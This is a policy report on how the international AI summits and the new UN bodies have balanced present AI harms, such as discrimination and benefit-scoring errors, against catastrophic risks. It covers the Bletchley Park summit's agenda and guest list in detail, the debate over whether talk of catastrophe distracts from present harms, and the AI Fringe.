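# Present harms and catastrophic risks at the global AI summits and the United Nations

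## What are the two agendas, and where have governments tried to join them?

Since November 2023 governments have discussed artificial intelligence at international summits, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over the same years the United Nations has set up an advisory group on AI, then a scientific panel and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Two groups have pressed their concerns at the summits and the UN. One wants governments to act on harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination and unfair treatment at work. The other fears that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe. The two groups compete for attention, funding and political effort, and governments have tried in several settings to deal with both sets of concerns.

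### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Present harms are damage that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, wrongful denial of benefits, loss of privacy and unfair management at work. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score benefit claims for risk, with lack of Dutch nationality as one risk factor. Officials checked the high-scoring claims, and over several years they wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded the money back. The software was only partly to blame, since the enforcement rules were also harsh. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model did one narrow job, unlike general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and it was far less capable than frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

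Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale. The usual examples are AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The companies added safeguards and then released the models. According to the report, it is hard to tell how far material obstacles still hold novices back.

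The harm to the Dutch parents is documented in individual case files, whereas the weapons tests only could not rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Campaigners on present harms can ask for a remedy, but those concerned with catastrophic risks mostly have to ask for precaution, which is harder to justify to a finance ministry and easier to dismiss as speculation.

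Rights groups, trade unions and AI ethics researchers are the main voices on present harms, while AI safety researchers, some frontier AI laboratories and security officials are the main voices on catastrophic risks. Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences, and over 80% of the collaborations behind them were within one of the two fields.

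Researchers in the two fields also seldom argue with each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model read 3,555 papers from both fields and score how far each one engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two. They then checked all the unusual cases themselves. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Among the remaining 163, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, while safety papers were about twice as likely to set ethical concerns beside their own without going further. Some of this disengagement is to be expected, since a paper on how an image classifier handles noisy data has no reason to discuss welfare policy. Neither study covers the unions, ministries and campaigners who attend summits.

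The two agendas still overlap: both include job loss, deepfakes and concentrated power. Labour conditions are a staple of AI ethics research, and Bengio and colleagues list labour market effects among their systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society. In the early evidence, they found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Their chapter on malicious use covers both biological weapons and deepfake sexual images made without the subject's consent. Rights groups object to a few companies' control over data and infrastructure today, while safety researchers fear what a small group could do with far more capable systems.

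People can use the same words and still be asking for different things. A union official who talks about AI and jobs may mean the scheduling software in a warehouse this month, while a safety researcher may mean the automation of most desk work within a decade. A summit session on "the future of work" could address either concern, or neither.

### Four kinds of forum

The host government sets each summit's guest list and agenda. No permanent secretariat carries the work from one host to the next, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues pointed out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a policy memo that predates the Paris summit. The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to a day of ministerial talks at Bletchley Park, and a smaller group of them to a leaders' session the next day. It capped attendance at about 100 people. The Paris summit, fifteen months later,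 drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The summits usually produce a declaration that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. Executives may attend, but only governments and blocs such as the European Union sign it, a pattern that *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces across the series. Companies can make separate voluntary commitments. At Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese firm Zhipu AI and others agreed to write safety frameworks for their frontier systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, ranks this as the summit's most significant achievement.

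Velasco and colleagues expect a small group of countries to reach agreement more easily, and a universal group to look more legitimate but produce weaker texts. They propose a core group of leading AI countries to govern advanced AI, and a wider group for AI in the public interest. Two of the memo's co-authors work at Google DeepMind. Neither group would clearly cover the case of someone who lost a benefit because of a bad risk score, although the wider one would also examine advanced AI's broader effects on society.

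Other groups hold events alongside the summit, and their organisers usually admit people whom the host government did not invite. The AI Fringe ran alongside Bletchley Park, and CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days in Paris, some of them run by the French government. Such events can produce research, recommendations, publicity and useful contacts, but nobody there can sign anything on a government's behalf. The agenda left to the side events is not always the same. In Paris, people discussed loss of control at the side events while the leaders talked about innovation.

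The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment of evidence by an appointed team of more than 30 writers, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, and companies and civil society groups (organisations outside government and business, such as unions, rights groups and research charities) comment on a draft. The writers keep full control of the content. They summarise what researchers know and make no policy recommendations. A draft came out at the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, the date on PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

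The UN Secretary-General did something similar in October 2023, when he convened 39 experts from 33 countries for a year as the High-level Advisory Body on AI. They served in a personal capacity, and their task also included making recommendations, which they did in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. The General Assembly did not create the body by resolution, so it is more like the expert assessments than the UN bodies that came after it.

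Those later bodies have a mandate from the whole UN membership. The UN General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years and who write a yearly report. The other is the Global Dialogue, which ends in a summary by its two chairs. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, every country will have a seat in the Dialogue, and companies, academics and civil society groups can register and send in written views. Neither body may deal with military AI. The Assembly did vote on the panel's members, with 117 countries in favour and two against, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

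| Date | Forum | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to September 2024 | UN advisory body; final report *Governing AI for Humanity* | Expert assessment, with recommendations |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Summit, with the AI Fringe beside it |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit; draft of the scientific report | Summit |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Expert assessment |
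| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit, with about 100 side events |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution on the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | UN bodies |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Expert assessment |
| 16–20 February 2026 (scheduled dates) | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Summit |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel begins its first term | UN body |
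| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | UN body |
| 3–4 May 2027 (planned) | Second Global Dialogue, New York | UN body |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Summit |
| September 2027 (planned) | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | UN member states' review |

The New Delhi dates come from Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a news agency story published the month before the summit. The first Global Dialogue, covered in Zhang's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). At the Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the next AI summit, whose theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council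 sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for it, AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Either agenda could fit under the second priority.

The Center on International Cooperation gives the UN dates for 2027 in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). UN members first committed to the panel and the Dialogue in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. At the Compact's review, the General Assembly may decide whether both continue on their present terms.

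### Four tests

The sections on each forum return to the same four questions. These questions are this report's own, and no government, summit host or UN body has agreed to them.

1. Do both agendas appear in the forum's text?
2. Do both get seats and time?
3. Does its evidence cover both?
4. Do commitments, money or law follow for both?

The first test is the easiest to check and to pass. The declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley Park passes because it focuses on the risks of frontier AI but also mentions human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The dispute over whether the summit itself left out present harms doesn't affect this result.

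Counting delegates is not enough for the second, because "civil society" covers both agendas. The civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society now, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks. A host can invite a dozen such groups and still hear from only one side. Time matters too, and time in a ministers' session is worth more than time on a panel in a side room.

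The third test is whether experts weighed research on both agendas rather than merely listing them. An assessment can leave a subject out for good reasons, but ministers who rely on it will then have nothing to consult on that subject.

The fourth is the hardest to apply, because a company may have already planned the policy it promises at a summit, and a parliament may pass an AI law for reasons of its own. A promise, a sum of money or a legal duty counts here only if people can trace it to the forum with some confidence.

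Passing the first test is little evidence of passing the fourth, mainly because words are easy to add to a declaration. Adding "fairness" or "safety" to a non-binding text obliges nobody to act, and it may win over a delegation that would otherwise complain. The people who would have to act on the words work in companies, benefits offices and national regulators, and are often not the officials who agreed to them. The next host then sets a new agenda, and no permanent office checks what happened to the old one.

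Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for a pattern in research and professional meetings. Two groups share a venue and state their priorities, but nobody presses the hard questions, and some people use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while keeping their own methods and commitments unchanged. They describe this as a possible danger, and their data come from papers, so this is not a finding about diplomats. But the Seoul summit looks rather like it. Governments there called for safety, innovation and inclusivity together, but the promises they secured from companies concerned the risks of frontier systems. The Paris declaration, by contrast, covered access to AI, labour markets and the environment, but CSIS found few concrete actions behind it. One was a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, which may produce good research but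 does not change anyone's terms of employment.

A fair objection to all four tests is that a forum may do better by sticking to one job. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to keep to advanced AI because no other international forum is devoted to it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN scientific panel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but accept that merging the two communities may be neither feasible nor desirable. Failing a test is therefore a fault only when no other forum does the rest of the work. For example, it is sensible for a summit to leave discrimination to the UN only if somebody at the UN then takes it up.

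## Did the Bletchley Park summit leave present harms out?

Present harms received some attention at the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration names several of them, one of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with frontier AI's effects on society, and groups that campaign on present harms had places there. But the British government had said beforehand that the topic would be narrow. No trade union was on the guest list, and almost all the follow-up work that governments agreed on was about frontier AI.

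### Two protests

The critics' first joint protest was an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent about 5.5 million workers, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the main American, European and international union federations among the signatories. Not all the critics were outsiders. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council, as a signatory.

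The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harms were people fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime. They argued that dealing with today's harms would also prepare governments for later ones.

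A second text, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), is much more specific about law. Twelve people and organisations taking part in the summit signed it on 1 November, before the summit had ended. They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already cover AI and to pass new ones that require independent testing, make someone liable when a system does damage, and let regulators impose penalties. They thought a decade of evidence on discrimination and privacy already justified compulsory testing and transparency, and that unanswered research questions in other areas were no reason to wait.

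The twelve signatories were seven organisations and five individuals. One of the organisations was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Its signature doesn't fit the idea that people worried about present harms and people worried about extreme risks were two opposed camps. In its own account of the week, it praised "real, meaningful progress" at the summit, and it had contributed to a government report on safety practices for frontier companies. It also wanted regulation, and more civil society groups to help scrutinise the companies. A group worried about AI-assisted biological weapons has as much reason to want enforceable rules as a group worried about benefit scores, because a company can drop a voluntary promise about either.

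Together, the two texts criticise the summit's topic, its guest list and the influence of AI companies. Each complaint needs separate evidence, because a summit's topic doesn't determine who is invited or how much influence companies have. For example, a summit on loss of control could have included many trade unionists.

### The topic

The UK government was open about which risks it had chosen for the summit. Its introduction for participants and the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety broadly enough to include economic or psychological harm to one person, but limits the summit to two categories of risk. These are misuse, such as a biological attack or cyberattack with AI's help, and loss of control. It names bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation as wider risks, and leaves them to national governments and "existing international processes", including work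 at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

Ministers and officials gave several reasons for this. They said that much more powerful models might arrive soon, and that even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said on a podcast that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier, according to Marsh's article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*. Sunak said at the Royal Society on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if it came about. A further, practical reason was that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wanted a focused meeting in a small venue, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

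There is a reasonable case for a division of labour. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, later defended Bletchley Park as a complement to wider work at the UN, the OECD and the G20. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act.

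The case is weaker for Britain itself. The government had left present harms partly to domestic policy, yet Sunak said in the same Royal Society speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) complained that he had also just promoted AI tools to catch benefit fraudsters. Rights groups had good reason to worry about that use after the Dutch childcare scandal. The Commons science and technology committee counted existential risk as one of twelve AI risks, and its Conservative chair, Greg Clark, asked what the government would now do about "the here and now risks", PoliticsHome reported.

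#### What the declaration commits governments to

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Early in the declaration, they address present harms, noting that AI is already used in housing, employment, education and justice and poses significant risks there. They list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues that need attention, and call them all critically important and urgent. The declaration does not use the words "discrimination" or "workers".

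The passage on frontier AI is longer and describes more severe harm. In it, governments see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not, and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The declaration also uses different verbs for present harms and frontier AI. Governments "welcome" other bodies' work on present harms, but they "resolve" to step up their own cooperation on frontier AI. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and for each government to develop policies at home, including ways to evaluate and test models. They also promise to support a research network on frontier safety. One sentence commits them to work together through existing forums on the "broad range of risks posed by AI", but it sets no task, so a government could keep every specific promise in the text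 without doing anything about biased hiring software.

#### What the roundtables covered

On the first day, delegates split into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) has a short summary of each roundtable, which officials discussed with its chair.

| Roundtable | Chair | Present harms in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | None |
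| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | None |
| 4. Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Threats to civil rights, fairness, equality and democracy |
| 5. What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | None |
| 6. What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Existing risks, "wider societal harms" |
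| 7. What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Global inequality |
| 8. What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | Existing risks of current models, concentration of power |

The fourth session was the main one for discussing present harms. Its chair, Marietje Schaake, also signed the civil society communiqué that day. Her summary calls for clearer application of existing rules on privacy and liability, and for tests of how people use a model in the real world. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the programme on 16 October, had listed bias among the session's subjects. The description published with the summaries leaves out the word, though Schaake's summary mentions fairness and equality.

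A week later, Clifford denied to MPs that organisers had dropped the subject (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said staff of the new UK AI Safety Institute had opened each roundtable with a presentation, including one on bias and social harms. They also had a demonstration, he said, in which a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when the user's messages suggested they were working class. He said he considered bias a safety risk, but that countries disagreed about whether it was one. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant beside him, said much of the institute's early work had not yet been peer reviewed.

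The summit's agenda covered bias, but only in frontier models. The open letter was mostly about other software, such as systems that rank workers, score borrowers or direct police patrols. The Dutch tax authority's risk model would have fallen outside the fourth roundtable, however many families it harmed. The government set its agenda by type of technology, while the letter's signatories cared about the type of harm. This is why officials and unions could disagree in good faith about whether the summit had covered bias.

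The range narrowed again on the second day, when ministers discussed AI-made disinformation and deepfakes in elections. They described these as risks already materialising, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November. Those summaries have nothing on discrimination or working conditions. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) has a section on current harms, which records that participants wanted governments to tackle them with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. But it points mainly to the Council of Europe and the G7 for action.

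The summit's evidence had the same limits as its agenda. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for delegates, leaves out systems that do only one kind of task, even powerful ones. Governments at the summit also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Bletchley Park therefore passes the first of the four tests, which concerns its text, more easily than the third, which concerns its evidence.

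### The guest list

The list of confirmed attendees on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page has 46 entries under "academia and civil society", 40 under industry, 27 under governments and seven under multilateral organisations. The government released the list on 31 October, the day after the open letter. It does not support Stephanie Hare's claim, made before the summit in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, that civil society was "noticeably absent" from it.

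The heading is applied loosely. Seventeen of the 46 organisations listed under it are universities or university centres, and another is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder that Clifford chaired.

The groups with a clear position divide roughly evenly between the two agendas. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology work mainly on present harms. The Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience work mainly on catastrophic risks. Mian told MPs that the idea of a split between civil society groups worried about today and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and the guest list gives his view some support. AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter and were also guests.

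Hare's claim about which groups were missing was better supported. She named labour unions, human rights groups and children's organisations. No union attended, nor did Amnesty, Liberty or any of the three bodies that coordinated the letter. A research institute can describe how scheduling software affects warehouse staff, but those staff did not elect it and it cannot bargain for them. Unions can bargain for workers, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which signed the letter, represents 191 million members.

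The government responded that it had consulted widely before the summit. It held official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade body for technology firms. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups, and the public could put questions to her and Clifford on social media. This was a real effort, but none of the four official partners was a union or a rights group.

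Limited space is a poor explanation for who was left out, since the government planned for about 100 participants and the Chair's Summary gives a figure of about 150 over the two days. Some delegates also thought the list was too short. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister responsible for digital affairs, said she would applaud "having more people at the table to represent themselves", as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported. The communiqué's signatories called themselves "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities that AI affects.

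### The influence of companies

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 34 of the 40 entries in the industry section of the attendee list were technology companies, and that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

The second day matters more for this complaint. Sunak chaired a session of allied governments and AI developers, which produced a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as the governments and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Some civil society representatives attended the second day's discussions, according to the Chair's Summary, but they were not parties to this agreement. The agreement was not binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could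 "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

So the complaint has some support. Companies also had early access, since Clifford and his colleague Jonathan Black began talking to governments and leading frontier developers in early September. By Marsh's figures, technology companies spent €113 million in a year lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society work on AI spends roughly €2 million a year.

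Some of the record suggests that companies did not write the agenda. Mian said the state needed to do its own testing partly because companies should not be "marking their own homework", which is close to what the communiqué demanded. The summary of the roundtable on developers calls company policies a baseline that cannot replace regulation. Several participants also expected voluntary promises to become law in time. Companies that had written the agenda would probably have kept these points out. The documents show that the companies had good access and got a result they could accept, but not that they chose the topic.

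The summit's narrow focus on frontier AI also spared the host government's own departments from scrutiny, though there is no evidence that ministers chose the topic for this reason. Frontier AI comes from a handful of developers, whereas the harms in the open letter come from thousands of employers, lenders and public offices that buy ordinary software. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

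### Kamala Harris and the word "existential"

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first afternoon, the day before she was due to attend. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. Harris said people call these existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they demanded global action.

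She then said that other threats already doing harm "also feel existential" to many people. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health cover through a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She also cited a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction, which she called existential for democracy. She proposed defining AI safety to cover the "full spectrum", from humanity as a whole to individuals and communities.

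Harris's speech gave present harms more prominence than they had at Bletchley Park, and she spoke for the government with the most frontier companies in its jurisdiction. The speech did this by using "existential" in a different sense. In debates on AI risk, the word usually refers to the scale of a loss, such as human extinction, but Harris used it for how much one person stands to lose. On the same day, the summary of Schaake's roundtable similarly described societal risks as an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights.

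Harris made a good case for taking present harms as seriously as catastrophic risks, but her argument doesn't help anyone decide what to do first. A wrongful imprisonment is as bad as she said, but it needs different remedies from a pandemic. It needs a court, a regulator and probably a ban or strict limits on some uses of facial recognition, while a pandemic calls for model testing and controls on the supply of DNA.

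Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had pledged an initial $200 million for public-interest work on AI, including workers' rights, transparency and the prevention of discrimination. This was new money for present harms, but it can't count as a result of the summit because it came from foundations and she announced it elsewhere.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

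Behind the complaint about topic is a broader claim, that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from harms already under way. *Nature* made it in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Critics have mostly put the claim in interviews and opinion pieces, where the steps are hard to see. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the steps out:

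1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives come to dominate debates on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.
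3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation. It attracted investors, and the pace of development then alarmed people. On executives, they answer that rich and powerful industries have always crowded into policy debates, and that tobacco and energy firms did so by playing down risks.

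They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 over a present harm, its biased and historically inaccurate pictures. They also point to California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They reject the second premise because they think attention is not a fixed quantity, and alarm about one risk may make people more alert to others. They concede that there could be "some" distraction, and some trade-offs between work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks.

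One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check the reasoning step by step. The argument's main weakness is that a critic of Bletchley Park need not show all four effects, only that fear of catastrophe shaped what political leaders chose to work on. The government's own introduction shows that it did. Swoboda and colleagues reply that such a focus is normal at international meetings, since climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But habitat loss has a UN convention and summits of its own, while in 2023 discrimination by AI was covered only by scattered work in several bodies.

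#### What the survey experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

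The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated existential and immediate risks. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

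Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, participants in the third study thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

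One result fits the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third study found no such drop, but only the second study had British participants, so the third cannot rule out a real effect in Britain.

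Some readers have taken the study to settle the matter. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments show how ordinary people rate risks after reading five headlines once. They do not measure the effects of years of news coverage, or what a government puts on an agenda, whom it invites or what it funds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise counts the result against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions of funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention.

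Public concern about present harms and catastrophic risks can grow at the same time, but a two-day summit has limited hours and seats. In this limited sense, the two topics did compete at Bletchley Park. Ministers could have spent the sessions on loss of control discussing welfare algorithms, and unions could have had the seats that went to frontier companies.

Whether the summit's focus on catastrophe took attention away from present harms depends on what would have happened without that focus. If Sunak would have held a broad AI summit anyway, it took up most of two days of ministers' time that could have gone to present harms. But it seems more likely that only the fear of catastrophe could have brought American and Chinese officials to the same meeting at a few months' notice. In that case, without that fear there would have been no summit, and so no roundtable on society.

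## What did the AI Fringe and the People's Panel add?

The AI Fringe, held in London the same week as the Bletchley Park summit, was open to people the British government had not invited to the summit. It gave present harms far more time than the summit did. It also hosted the People's Panel on AI, a small group of ordinary people who followed the week's debates and wrote seven recommendations. But there is little evidence that either the Fringe or the panel changed government policy. The Fringe also did more to broaden the discussion than to bring the agendas on present harms and catastrophic risks together, since none of its partners worked mainly on catastrophic risks.

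### Five days at the British Library

The Fringe ran from Monday 30 October to Friday 3 November 2023, with most of the main talks at the British Library. Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, describes it as completely independent of the summit and lists a theme for each day. Monday was about AI for everyone, and Tuesday was about what AI safety means in practice. Wednesday covered biology, people, culture and climate. Thursday covered work, safety, law and democracy, and Friday was about what comes next.

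The AI Fringe organisers set out three goals in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a paper published in early 2024. They wanted to bring industry, civil society and academia together on "safe and beneficial AI", to give a platform to all communities, including historically underrepresented ones, and to help organisations understand AI well enough to benefit from it. The third goal gave companies a commercial reason to take part.

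Thursday's AI Fringe programme came closest to covering both present harms and catastrophic risks. While ministers and AI companies at Bletchley Park discussed how to test new models, the Fringe held sessions at the British Library on the future of work, law and bias, AI safety cultures, and information and democracy, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). Officials from Britain's competition, communications, financial and data protection regulators also shared a panel that week, according to their joint forum, the DRCF (2023). Some of these regulators would have to act if a lender used a biased credit model.

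But "safety" at the Fringe did not always mean catastrophic risk. The session Smith picked out was about managing a broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme". According to Neff's (2023) *AI Safety Summit Diary*, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told the audience on Tuesday that frontier models "are not conscious and won't become so". His remark addresses a fear common in films, but a model doesn't need to be conscious to help someone make a biological weapon.

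The sessions on work on Monday and Thursday listed no one from a trade union, although the TUC had coordinated that week's open letter. On Monday the British Academy and University College London held a free public debate on AI and good work, with panellists from a research institute, a publishers' association, an accountancy firm and a law firm. Thursday's speakers included a bank's head of AI ethics, an official from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and an expert from the professional body for personnel managers.

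### The partners

Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised the Fringe. Its 24 partners included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Institute for the Future of Work, but also Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and Workday. About half were companies or business groups, and none was a union.

The Fringe was less oppositional than the open letter, and some campaigners who protested about the Bletchley Park summit also worked with people who had helped prepare it. Three of the government's four official partners before the summit, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, were also Fringe partners. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the letter, organised the People's Panel and helped edit the *Perspectives* paper.

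The mix also led to useful contacts. On Tuesday evening the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke at a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters. Two days later the company's head of policy and an investor from Radical Ventures invited people from the summit and the Fringe to dinner. Neff, who runs the Minderoo Centre at Cambridge, met Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Deb Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, at the dinner. She wrote that they all agreed how much work remained. The dinner is weak evidence of influence in either direction, though it does show that a frontier company had the money to host such events.

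In their chapter of the *Perspectives* paper, the civil society groups praise the work on show at the Fringe but complain that much of it ran on "good will without proper support". The criticism comes from people who helped to put on the event. It also applies to this report's second test, on seats and time, because a small charity may get a seat on a panel but still be unable to spare someone for a week.

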